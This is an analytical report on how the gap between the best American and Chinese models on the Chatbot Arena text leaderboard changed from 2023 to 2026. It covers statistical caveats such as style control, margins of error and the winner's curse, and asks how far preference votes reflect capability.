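Without style control, R1 was ahead of o1 but 21 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which Google had released the same week. With style control, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dropped below both R1 and o1. This fits China Daily's account of 24 January, in which R1 was third in one ranking and tied with o1 for first in the other.

Arena's May 2026 post says that "the US has never lost #1", which is consistent with a tie because o1 was also in first place. State of AI's 2026 forecast page, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, also reports that no Chinese model has "taken and held" the top position.

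"Briefly matched" is therefore the accurate description. Even in spring 2025, when R1 had about 13,800 votes and o1 about 26,200, their ordinary scores had margins of error of about 6 and 4 points, too wide to separate two models five points apart. R1 had "surpassed" o1 in the ordinary ranking, where its lead had reached 8 points by that spring, but the top American model in that ranking was Google's. The scores up to February 2025 provide no evidence that the countries traded first place several times, and Arena's statement rules it out for the text leaderboard up to May 2026.

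The tie was also short. The 29 January version of ChatGPT-4o-latest ranks above both R1 and o1 with style control, so R1 probably lost its share of first place once that version had enough votes to be listed.

### Why do the 2025 and 2026 editions disagree?

The 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index give different gaps for February 2025, though DeepSeek has the best Chinese score in both. In the 2025 edition, DeepSeek scores 1,362 and trails a Google model by 23 points. In the 2026 edition, it scores 1,400 and trails o1, the top American model, by 5 points.

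A uniform shift in the scale can't explain this. Adding 38 points to every score would raise R1's from 1,362 to 1,400, but it would also raise Google's from 1,385 to 1,423, and no American model is above 1,405 in the 2026 edition. Google's lead over R1 therefore shrank by at least 18 points, from 23 to no more than 5.

Style control is the most likely reason the 2025 and 2026 charts differ. Stanford HAI used it for the 2026 chart but doesn't mention it beside the 2025 one. The 2025 figures closely match the scores without style control on Hugging Face, where Google's best models from that winter were 21 points ahead of R1. Turning on style control for the same votes moves Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from above R1 to below it.

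The exact date probably also matters. The 2025 edition's scores are from mid-February. The 2026 edition dates its scores only to "February 2025", but its American leader is o1, which would better fit the start of the month, before the newer ChatGPT-4o-latest was on the leaderboard. How much of the 18 points comes from the date and how much from style control is unknown.

Arena also changed its methods between the two editions. It revised its vote filters and weighting in July 2025 and started applying the filters more consistently in January 2026. LMArena reported that the January revision had little effect on the rankings, though scores based on few votes could change more.

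It isn't clear whether any of this affected the old scores in the 2026 chart. Arena has released a public dataset of its leaderboard history from May 2023 onward, which it describes as the leaderboards it published, each with its publication date. That would suggest that the old scores haven't changed. But LMSYS (2024) introduced style control only in August 2024, so someone must have calculated at least the style-controlled scores for earlier dates afterward. It isn't known which votes and filters they used.

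The two figures for May 2023 both show a very large American lead, but they are even harder to reconcile. Arena's figure of 278 points is at least 44 points lower than the gap in the AI Index 2026, and Arena didn't specify the two models, the day or the style setting in its post. Chance could account for a good part of the difference, because the second leaderboard had only about 2,000 votes per model, which makes the gap between two models uncertain by at least 20 points.

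The February 2025 gap depends more on the week the scores were collected than on the edition of the report. When Stanford HAI collected its data for the 2025 report, xAI's best score was 1,288, for Grok-2. In the later copy on Hugging Face, a preview of Grok-3 dated 24 February had an ordinary score of 1,404, 45 points above R1. The 2025 report measured the gap near a low point, just before a new group of American models arrived.

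## How has the gap moved since February 2025?

The American lead has gone up and down since DeepSeek-R1 came within five points of o1, with no lasting trend. It was 39 points in March 2026, fell to 13 at the start of August and was back at 39 by mid-November. Both countries' best models improved in those months, but at different times.

The figures from July onwards come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly article on Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 ("IT Home"). Each article lists the top ten models on the text leaderboard and the highest-ranked Chinese models below them, with vote counts and margins of error. IT之家 doesn't state the style setting, but Claude Opus 4.6 has about the same score in its tables as in the AI Index, so the two sets of figures probably belong to the same series.

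In the table, the numbers in brackets are votes. From July, the margin on each gap combines the margins on the two scores.

| Date | Figures from | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stanford HAI | o1: 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1: 1,400 | 5 |
| Later in 2025 | Stanford HAI | Gemini 3 Pro and others: no scores | Qwen3-235B and others: no scores | not given |
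| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview: 1,464 | 39 |
| 14 May 2026 | Arena's post on X | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking: no score | Ernie 5.1: no score | 29 |
| 6–12 July | IT之家 | Claude Fable 5: 1,505 ±8 (7,252) | Qwen 3.7 Max Preview: 1,475 ±10 (3,719) | 30 ±13 |
| 13–19 July | IT之家 | Claude Fable 5: 1,507 ±7 (8,819) | Kimi K3: 1,486 ±11 (3,024) | 21 ±13 |
| 27 July–2 August | IT之家 | Claude Fable 5: 1,509 ±6 (17,799) | Qwen 3.8 Max: 1,496 ±10 (3,327) | 13 ±12 |
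| 31 August–6 September | IT之家 | Claude Fable 5: 1,507 ±5 (27,189) | Kimi K3: 1,489 ±5 (18,090) | 18 ±7 |
| 9–15 November | IT之家 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,526 ±10 (4,273) | Kimi K3: 1,487 ±4 (41,402) | 39 ±11 |
| 16–22 November | IT之家 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,527 ±10 (4,262) | Kimi K3: 1,488 ±4 (44,364) | 39 ±11 |
| 23–29 November | IT之家 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,527 ±10 (4,255) | Kimi K3: 1,488 ±4 (45,111) | 39 ±11 |

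An American model ranked first on each of these dates. In 2026, the top American model's expected share of the votes against the top Chinese model ranged from 51.9% in early August to 55.6% in March and November.

### The rest of 2025

The AI Index gives no scores for the two countries' best models between February 2025 and March 2026. Stanford HAI says only that the percentage gap moved between "near parity" and "low single digits". One per cent of the Chinese models' scores in that period is 14 or 15 points, so the gap could have been anything from a tie to 40 points or more.

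New American models soon ended the near-tie of February 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March, followed Grok-3 and reached first place on Arena.

The gap was probably about as wide in late 2025 as in March 2026. For the second half of 2025, the chart labels Gemini 3 Pro, from November, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B whose name suggests a date of July. Later scores give a rough idea of the distance between them. Gemini 3 Pro had 1,486 points in July 2026. Alibaba's best score in March 2026 was 1,449, so Qwen3-235B can't have scored higher than that. If the scale barely moved between March and July, the two models were at least 37 points apart. The gap would have been narrower if another Chinese company had a much better model than Qwen3-235B by late 2025.

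### New models

Between March and early September 2026, the gap narrowed because the top Chinese score rose by 25 points while the top American score rose by only 4. ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, held the top Chinese place in turn. On the American side, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 replaced its Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, but voters barely preferred it. It led the thinking version of Opus 4.6 by one point in both early July and late November.

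The gap then widened from 18 points in early September to 39 in late November, almost entirely because Google raised the top American score. Kimi K3's score fell only from 1,489 to 1,488. The 21-point increase in the gap is larger than its margin of error of about 13 points.

When Gemini 4 Carbon joined the leaderboard, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, already led Kimi K3 by about 35 points (1,522 to 1,487).

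Kimi K3 fell from 12th in early September to 22nd in late November because so many new American models entered just above it. Its score dropped by only one point. Qwen 3.8 Max was fifth at the start of August with a score of 1,496. By late November, that score would have ranked outside the top ten.

The gap can also compare models of different ages, because labs release them at different times. In late November, the top US model was a Google model that had joined the leaderboard that month, while the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had joined in July. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than K3, at 1,483 ±8. Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max had appeared on other Arena leaderboards but not in the top 30 for text. If it enters the text leaderboard with a higher score than K3, the gap will shrink that week.

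Stanford HAI found the same sawtooth pattern in the gap between closed and open-weight models. The best closed model's lead fell to 7 points in August 2024, after Meta released Llama 3.1, and grew to 49 by March 2026 as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released stronger closed models.

The gap between the top US and Chinese models was 39 points in both March and November, although the top models changed and both countries' top scores rose by 24 points. In March, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview was 39 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. In November, Kimi K3 was 15 points behind that same American model, less than half the March deficit.

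The lag can also be measured in months. Kimi K3 joined the leaderboard in July 2026 with a score of 1,486, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, so the best Chinese model was about level with an American model from eight months earlier. In late November, no Chinese model had caught up with Claude Opus 4.6, which had led in March. Small differences in score can change the measured lag a lot, though, because American scores rose so little between March and September. Another 15 points would have put Kimi K3 ahead of every American model of the summer except Fable 5, and almost level with that one.

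### New votes for old models

The gap can also change when no company releases a model, because Arena recalculates every score as new votes arrive. Claude Fable 5 lost four points in one week in early July and had regained them by the start of August. When the gap is 20 or 30 points, a four-point change alone can look like progress by one country.

Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking's lead over Baidu's Ernie 5.1 grew from 29 points in Arena's post of 14 May to 36 in the table for 6–12 July, where the models scored 1,504 and 1,468. The headline gap barely changed, reaching 30 points, because Qwen 3.7 Max Preview had overtaken Ernie as the best Chinese model by July.

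Several things could explain the seven extra points. Arena had begun counting votes from converted chats two days before its post, and as those votes accumulated, they changed the mix of prompts behind the scores. The difference could also be due to chance, since the margin of error on the July gap between the two models is about 6 points and the May margin may have been wider.

By contrast, the overall scale was steady in the second half of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking, which Arena later relabelled "High", scored between 1,503 and 1,505 in all seven weekly tables, so changes in other models' scores over this period are unlikely to come from a shift in the whole scale.

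### Qwen 3.8 Max and the problem of early scores

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max produced the smallest gap of 2026, but most of its advantage over other Chinese models soon disappeared. It entered the leaderboard in fifth place in the week ending 2 August, with 1,496 points. Reporting the result, IT之家 wrote that the distance to the best foreign models was still shrinking. Five weeks later the model had fallen to 22nd place, with 1,480 points.

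| Date in 2026 | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July–2 August | 1,496 ±10 | 3,327 |
| 31 August–6 September | 1,480 ±6 | 13,346 |
| 9–15 November | 1,484 ±5 | 36,936 |
| 23–29 November | 1,484 ±4 | 41,147 |

If 1,484 is about right, the first score was 12 points too high, slightly more than its margin of 10. About one score in twenty should miss by more than its margin. If each score were a simple average of its votes, the 10,000 votes that Qwen received between early August and early September would average about 1,475 points, and the 28,000 after that about 1,486. Arena's real calculation is more complicated, but chance would not usually produce swings this large with so many votes. The mix of prompts, voters or opponents probably changed as well.

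Other newcomers were much more stable. Three more models entered these tables with about 5,000 votes or fewer and later had more than 20,000:

| Model | First score | Latest score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 1,496 ±10 | 1,484 ±4 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1,504 ±11 | 1,502 ±5 | −2 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 1,486 ±11 | 1,488 ±4 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 1,494 ±9 | 1,497 ±4 | +3 |

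Early scores aren't always too high. But the least accurate one also determined the gap between the two countries that week, and chance alone doesn't explain this.

### Why the highest score is often too high

The top-model gap compares only the highest score from each country, which is more likely than other scores to be inflated by luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. When several models are about equally good, the one that ranks first is usually the one that benefited most from chance variation in the votes.

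If a country has five equally good models, each scored with a margin of error of plus or minus 10 points, the highest of the five scores will on average be about 6 points above the models' true level. With margins of plus or minus 4 points, it will be a little over 2 points above.

New models benefit most because they have the fewest votes. If an established leader has a margin of error of 4 points, a newcomer from the same country that is really 5 points worse but has a margin of 10 still has nearly a one in five chance of scoring higher. That would raise the country's top score, whereas a lower score would have no effect on the gap.

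The effect can make the gap too small or too large, depending on which country's leading model is newer. In early August the Chinese leader had 3,327 votes and the American one had 17,799, so the 13-point gap was probably too small. In late November the American leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 4,255 votes and the Chinese leader, Kimi K3, had 45,111, so the 39-point gap may be too large. This kind of luck exaggerates the swings in the series because it adds to the apparent gain of whichever country has just released a model.

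More votes usually narrow a model's margin of error, but Carbon seems to have stopped receiving them. Its total fell from 4,273 to 4,262 to 4,255 in three weeks, while Argon gained about 8,000 votes. One would expect such small decreases if Arena was removing some old votes through its filters and adding no new ones. Carbon's margin of error was still 10 points in the last of the three tables, and it may stay there. Qwen 3.7 Max Preview, the Chinese leader in early July, was in the same position. Its total fell from 3,719 votes to 3,695 over the next three weeks.

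A more cautious estimate of the gap in late November uses Argon, which scored 1,520 ±5 points from 28,856 votes. Argon led Kimi K3 by 32 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so it would be expected to win 54.6% of the votes between the two.

The earlier gaps can be corrected with hindsight, by giving each model its latest listed score and then choosing the best model that each country had at the time:

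| Week in 2026 | Gap at the time | Gap with later scores |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 July | 30 | 29 |
| 13–19 July | 21 | 16 |
| 27 July–2 August | 13 | 16 |
| 31 August–6 September | 18 | 16 |
| 23–29 November | 39 | 39 |

With these scores, Qwen 3.8 Max never led the Chinese models, because Kimi K3 was already on the leaderboard and scored slightly higher. The gap's small movements between mid-July and September disappear, leaving a fall from 29 points to 16 when Kimi K3 arrived and a rise to between 32 and 39 with Gemini 4.

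### Which version of Claude Opus 4.6?

Stanford HAI is inconsistent about which version of Claude Opus 4.6 it used for the March figure of 39 points. Arena lists a thinking version, which reasons before it answers, and one that answers directly. In the chart comparing the two countries, Stanford HAI labels the top American model "claude-opus-4-6", with a score of 1,503. In the chart comparing closed and open-weight models, which uses the same March export, it attributes that score to "claude-opus-4-6-thinking".

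Both versions may have had 1,503 points in that export, but later tables make this less likely. In July the thinking version was 6 points ahead of the direct version, 1,504 to 1,498, and in early August it was 8 ahead. Each had around 60,000 votes or more, so the difference is probably real. It is also close to the seven-point difference between the country chart and Stanford HAI's chart of the live leaderboard, where the thinking version has roughly 1,510 points. The country chart may therefore show the direct version, even though the thinking version was the best American model.

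Replacing 1,503 with 1,510 would raise the gap to 46 points, which corresponds to the US model winning 56.6% of the votes, but this mixes scores from two downloads. Several of the 15 models in the live chart rank below ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, and even the lowest has about 1,464 points. Dola-Seed therefore probably scored above 1,464 that day, which would make the gap in the live chart smaller than 46 points.

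An uncertainty of up to seven points is larger than the gap of February 2025. It matters more now that the 2026 series has a range of 26 points than it did when the American lead was 300 points.

Variants also give a company more chances to have the highest score, since any of them can get a lucky result. In early August Anthropic had seven entries in the top ten, including the two versions of Opus 4.6, two of Opus 4.7 and two of the newer Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 1,492 on its "high" setting and 1,490 on "max", so more reasoning doesn't guarantee a better result. American companies had far more entries near the top than Chinese companies, which had only three of the 30 highest-ranked models in late November.

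The labels can be misleading. Arena listed Gemini 4 Neon as "High" with 5,555 votes one week and as "xHigh" with 5,611 the next. It had probably just renamed the model, since a new one would be unlikely to have almost the same number of votes, but IT之家 reported the second listing as a new entry.

### Closing, closed or fluctuating?

Arena wrote in a May 2026 post that the race "keeps closing", and the gap kept shrinking until early August. At its average rate of decline between March and early August, it would have reached zero in October. Instead, it tripled between early August and mid-November. At the end of November, the gap was at least as large as in March and much larger than in February 2025.

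The gap is still large enough to detect, though whether it has "closed" depends on how small a difference counts as negligible. Even the 13-point gap in early August was just outside its margin of error, and the later scores put the American lead that week at 16 points, with a margin of about 6. In the summer, IT之家 described leading models within 30 points of each other as statistically close, but the margin of error on the difference between two models with more than 50,000 votes each is under 6 points.

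The AI Index's description of the gap as "effectively closed" is still defensible on practical grounds, since few users would notice a lead of this size. But the same argument would apply to many pairs of American models. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Kimi K3 by 39 points, only modestly more than its 26-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which was in tenth place.

"Fluctuated", the word Stanford HAI uses beside its own chart, best describes how the gap has moved since February 2025. In 2026, the gap ranged from 0.9% to 2.7% of the top Chinese model's score.

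## Does a higher Arena score mean a more capable model?

A lead of several hundred points on Arena almost certainly reflects a difference in ability, but a lead of 20 or 30 points between two of the best models may not. This is because visitors vote for the answer they like better, and many of their questions are too easy to show what the stronger model can do. For example, in late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released that month for the hardest technical work, had almost the same score as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

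### Preference and correctness

Arena doesn't require visitors to check facts or run code before they vote, and people who ask a question because they don't know the answer often have trouble spotting a mistake.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, measured how well votes match correctness in maths. They took 135,634 votes cast on 53 models from April to July 2025 and selected the maths questions with one verifiable answer. Two AI models marked both answers to each question, and the researchers kept the 2,143 questions on which the markers agreed.

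Both answers were correct for 67% of these questions. For another 23%, only one answer was correct, and voters picked it 74% of the time. Their mistakes involved complex formulas and calculations that need precision, such as taxes and discounts. When both answers were correct, voters still chose a winner 56% of the time, apparently for the style of explanation. They didn't agree on a style, though. Half of the winning answers stood out for being concise and almost half for being elaborate.

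These figures allow a rough estimate of how many points accuracy adds to a model's score. Suppose one model answers every maths question correctly and another gets 10% wrong. If the better model wins 74% of the votes on the questions its rival gets wrong and half the votes on the rest, it wins 52.4% overall, a lead of 17 points. If voters caught every error, it would win 55% overall, a lead of 35 points. Both leads are smaller than the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

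### Who votes, and on what?

Arena's voters are people who chose to visit a site for comparing AI models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The paper identified voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be whole offices or universities.

About 57% of those votes were on English prompts. Chen and colleagues checked that their results held in each of the seven most common languages, but they did not rank models by language, so their figures don't show whether Chinese models do better with people who write in Chinese.

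About 30% of prompts in the 2025 votes concerned software and AI development, which suggests that programmers have a large influence on the ranking. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there". Voters chose a winner for 79% of these, compared with 72.5% of all prompts, even though the replies usually differed little. Variations on the trick question "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" appeared 205 times.

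Jung and colleagues also found that the ranking depends on the topic. They sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared the models' win rates in each with their overall win rates. The order in applied engineering was close to the overall order (a rank correlation above 0.93, where 1 means identical), but in data processing and analysis the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five in that category.

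Some of the largest differences involve Chinese models. MiniMax-M1, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, was 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Moonshot's Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower on questions about political or historical disputes than it did overall. It was one of the three models most likely to take one side in such disputes instead of setting out several views, along with a version of DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen3 model. Most of the 22 refusals in this group were on Chinese political or historical issues, such as the Tiananmen Square protests.

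It isn't clear that voters punished one-sided answers. In 81 votes between a one-sided and a balanced answer, the one-sided answer won 54%, a difference from an even split that could be due to chance. Only 1,158 prompts, under 1% of the total, concerned disputes of this kind, so they could have had little effect on a model's overall score.

People also differ in their tastes, but it is hard to say how much. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users from an early set of votes. With the Bradley-Terry model, these personal rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall one, which would make the overall ranking almost useless for predicting a typical user's. But with Elo ratings calculated from the same votes, the average was 0.43.

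The users had written an average of 59 prompts each, and there were about 20 models, so each user had compared each model about six times on average. That is far too few for a reliable ranking, so the correlations would be low even if everyone had the same taste. The big difference between the two methods is another sign that much of the disagreement is noise.

### Why easy questions hide differences

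If two models both answer a question well, the vote between them is close to a coin toss. The more questions of this kind visitors ask, the closer the models' scores will be, however different the models are on hard questions. Suppose a fraction h of questions is hard enough to separate two models, and the stronger one gets a share w of the votes on those. If the votes on all other questions split evenly, its overall share is:

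0.5 + h × (w − 0.5)

The table shows the result when one question in five is hard:

| Stronger model's share on hard questions | Gap on hard questions | Overall share | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 points | 55% | 35 points |
| 90% | 382 points | 58% | 56 points |
| 100% | unlimited | 60% | 70 points |

Even a model that won every vote on the hard questions could lead by no more than 70 points overall. The 35 points in the first row are close to the best American model's lead in November 2026. A gap of that size could come from a lead of nearly 200 points on difficult work or from a small lead on everything, and the overall score doesn't show which.

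This also affects the trend, because as models improve and many people keep asking similar questions, fewer questions separate the leading models. If the hard share fell from 40% to 20% and the stronger model still won 75% of the votes on hard questions, the overall gap would halve from 70 points to 35. The gap between two countries could shrink this way even if the trailing country's models didn't catch up at all on hard questions.

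More votes make a small gap between models easier to detect, but they don't widen a gap that easy questions have compressed. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) calculates that reliably detecting a 55% preference takes 617 informative comparisons, or 1,372 comparisons in total if 55% of them carry no information. Arena has far more votes than that on its leading models.

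Arena has tried to deal with this by ranking models separately on difficult prompts. It added a category for them in May 2024, after growing interest in prompts that test the limits of current models (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*). In November 2025 it launched Arena Expert, a stricter ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users.

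LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general and expert scores of 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control on. In the general ranking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460, 5 points behind xAI's Grok 4.1 at 1,465. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 scored 1,545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1,440, a 105-point lead that would give Opus 4.5 about 65% of the votes between the two.

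The same comparison shows how each company's models do on expert prompts:

| Company | Country | Models | Average change from general to expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 17 | +22 |
| xAI | US | 10 | +3 |
| OpenAI | US | 26 | −3 |
| Google | US | 16 | −15 |
| Alibaba | China | 20 | +14 |
| DeepSeek | China | 10 | −2 |

The average change from general to expert prompts, weighted by the number of models, is about +1 point for the four American companies and +9 for the two Chinese ones. So the Chinese models as a group did not owe their general scores to easy questions. However, these averages include many old and small models, so they are weak evidence about the best model from each country. The largest gain for any model was 85 points, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the largest for a Chinese model was 64, for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. Switching to expert prompts would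 therefore move the gap between those two models by 21 points in Claude's favor.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2

The leaderboard for the week ending 29 November 2026 allows a test using several models from one company. IT之家 lists Claude Opus 4.6 seventh at 1,503 ±3, Claude Fable 5.2 eighth at 1,502 ±8, and Claude Opus 4.8 30th at 1,482. Given their combined margins of error, Fable 5.2 could be at most about 8 points ahead of Opus 4.6, which corresponds to 51.1% of the votes between them.

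Opus 4.6 is by far the oldest of the three models. In February, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests (*Opus 4.6*, 2026). Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May (Axios, *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By then, Anthropic no longer treated Opus 4.6 as its flagship. Dubach (2026) calls it a "legacy model" that Anthropic may retire as early as February 2027.

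Anthropic's own results show large advances over that period. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, against 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. This benchmark tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project. Carbon ran at a lower effort setting, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. On Arena, Carbon is 25 points ahead of Fable 5.2.

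Other tests compare successive Claude models directly. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* includes Anthropic's reported results for Opus 4.8 and 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports results from the company's own software-engineering test, APEX-SWE.

| Newer and older model | Test | Test results | Arena scores, late November |
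|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 | SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2% and 64.3% | 1,482 and 1,501 |
| Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | APEX-SWE | 65.5% and 45.3% | 1,504 and 1,482 |
| Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 | APEX-SWE | 65.5% and 41.3% | 1,504 and 1,501 |

In the first row, the model with the better test result has the lower Arena score. IT之家 doesn't give a margin of error for Opus 4.8, but even if it were 10 points, the 19-point deficit would be too large to attribute to chance. In the last row, Fable 5 solves far more of the software tasks than Opus 4.7, but voters barely prefer it.

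Not every test shows such a jump. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index. But Anthropic's models have clearly improved overall, and the text leaderboard barely reflects it. The highest-scoring Claude model in November, Opus 5.5, was only four points ahead of Opus 4.6, which is within the margin of error.

The text leaderboard still separates some strong models, although the arithmetic of easy questions and the expert scores of Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 support the view that it no longer can. Gemini 4 Argon led Opus 4.6 by 17 points, with a margin of error of about 6. Opus 4.8 also ranked far below its predecessors, which would not happen if the leaderboard had simply hit a ceiling.

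The other reading is that voters can tell the models apart but don't value the extra capability in conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but judged that it would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. He still prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. Anthropic also recommends Opus 5.5 for most work. When Anthropic released the first Fable model, it said the model's lead over other Claude models grew as tasks became longer and more complex.

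Preference and capability also diverge outside Arena, on a test of office work called AA-Briefcase. Fable 5.2 met more of the written requirements, but Opus 5.5 scored higher when judges compared the work head to head, by 1,800 points to 1,785, according to Franzen.

The second reading explains more of the November table, because it allows a newer model to be better at long technical jobs and slightly less pleasant to talk to. Easy questions also matter, because they leave the extra capability unused. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting spends an average of 44 minutes on each Intelligence Index task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Few people ask a chatbot questions that need that much work. Fable 5.2 ranks first on Arena's separate leaderboards for web development and agents, where the tasks are longer.

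Safety restrictions may also lower Fable's score. Anthropic built the Fable models to decline some requests on cybersecurity and biology, and by default an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer in their place. If Arena's version refused 2% of prompts and lost those votes, it would score about 7 points below an otherwise equal model. If Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, the difference would be well under one point. It is unknown which of these happens on Arena.

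### Can one line connect 2023 and 2026?

The American line in the AI Index's chart shows GPT-4 at 1,322 points in May 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 in March 2026. Taken literally, the 181-point difference means that GPT-4 would still win 26% of the votes against Opus 4.6. That figure depends on a chain of comparisons through all the models released in between. It also depends on Arena keeping its scale at the same level, and people voting in the same way, for three years.

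Chen and colleagues tested that last condition, using only models that had not changed since their release. If the same two models get different verdicts a year later, the cause must be the voters, their prompts or the website. The study measured how often voters rejected both answers as bad, and how often the stronger model won when voters picked a winner.

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose for all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rise remained after the researchers accounted for the difficulty, language and subject of the prompts, and it also appeared in periods when the website didn't change. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote.

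The average model on Arena improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that the later one would be expected to score about 78% against the earlier one. Yet across the whole site, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%), probably because better models had raised their expectations.

Harsher voters still preferred the stronger model about as often when they chose between the two answers. Its share of those votes showed no trend over seven and a half months of 2024 (0.00 points a month), and the data rule out a total change of more than about 2 points in either direction. This is reassuring for Arena's rankings, which depend on which model people prefer and not on whether they are satisfied.

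The order of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between their scores. Arena counts a rejection of both answers as a tie, so more rejections bring the scores closer together. In 2024 the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that had a winner. At that rate, if the share of votes with a winner fell from 70% to 56%, roughly the drop that Chen and colleagues found, the gap between two unchanged models would shrink from 82 points to 65. The effect is smaller for newer models because they keep up with the rising standard, so it matters more for comparisons between old models than between the latest American and Chinese ones.

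When the same pairs of models are compared over time, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner fell during the first months of 2023 voting. From December, it was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than in May. This may be partly chance, because there were few votes and few models at the start. If the drop is real, changes in the voting could account for part of the fall in the American lead during 2023.

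The study ends on 14 August 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview and well before DeepSeek-R1. Preferences may not have stayed as stable over the next two years, when models began to reason at length and Arena changed its mix of prompts.

A single line for each country still shows which country led at a given date and by what share of the votes, because both scores on that date come from the same voters and the same scale. The slope of the line is a poor guide to how fast models improved, and a 39-point gap in 2026 may not reflect the same difference in ability as a 39-point gap in 2023.

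### The case for preference votes

Arena's visitors write new questions every day, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers in advance, as it could with a fixed test whose questions have leaked. Some prompts recur, but the strawberry question made up only about 0.15% of the 2025 votes. Developers can still adapt a model to what voters like.

Blind voting is especially useful for comparing American and Chinese models, because people may have strong views about either country. Arena also picks the pair, so a company's supporters can't just choose its model and vote for it.

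Arena questions are closer to ordinary use than those in most benchmarks. Besides programming, people ask about cooking, travel, health and relationships, or want help with a story or a letter. Most of these requests have no answer key, and the quality of a story or letter depends largely on what the reader prefers. A company choosing a model for a general chatbot has good reason to care about a score that measures those preferences.

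Preference is also related to correctness, with a correlation of 0.71 in the maths questions that Jung and colleagues checked. Arena scores reflect large improvements too, with the average score of the models in its battles rising by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024.

Arena votes are more informative for a particular purpose when they come from similar work. Visitors can filter the text leaderboard by expert prompts and by occupation.

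## Can developers or the platform's rules tilt the ranking?

Developers can raise their Arena scores without making a more capable model, mainly by testing many unreleased versions under code names and publishing only the best one's score. Luck probably accounts for less than 15 points of this gain, and that part shrinks as new votes arrive. In early 2025, nearly all the unreleased versions that outside researchers could trace belonged to American companies, so the practice probably made the American lead look somewhat larger than it was.

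*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted the variants. Stanford HAI bases its caution about adaptation to Arena on this paper but doesn't mention Arena's detailed reply. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a Canadian company whose models Arena ranks. The researchers became suspicious in late 2024, when Arena seemed to show Cohere's open-weight model less often than closed models. Their data cover 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, and come mostly from records Arena had published or shared with Cohere.

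### Private variants

Arena leaves battles with private variants out of the data it publishes. To find these variants, Singh and colleagues ran a program that started 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. Arena doesn't count votes from such conversations, so the program should not have affected the scores.

The table shows their results for the main American and Chinese developers on the text leaderboard. The last column gives the highest share of one day's battles that any of the developer's models took part in.

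| Developer | Country | Private variants found | Highest daily share for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | US | 27 | 17.9% |
| Google | US | 10 | 34.2% |
| Amazon | US | 7 | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | US | 2 | 34.0% |
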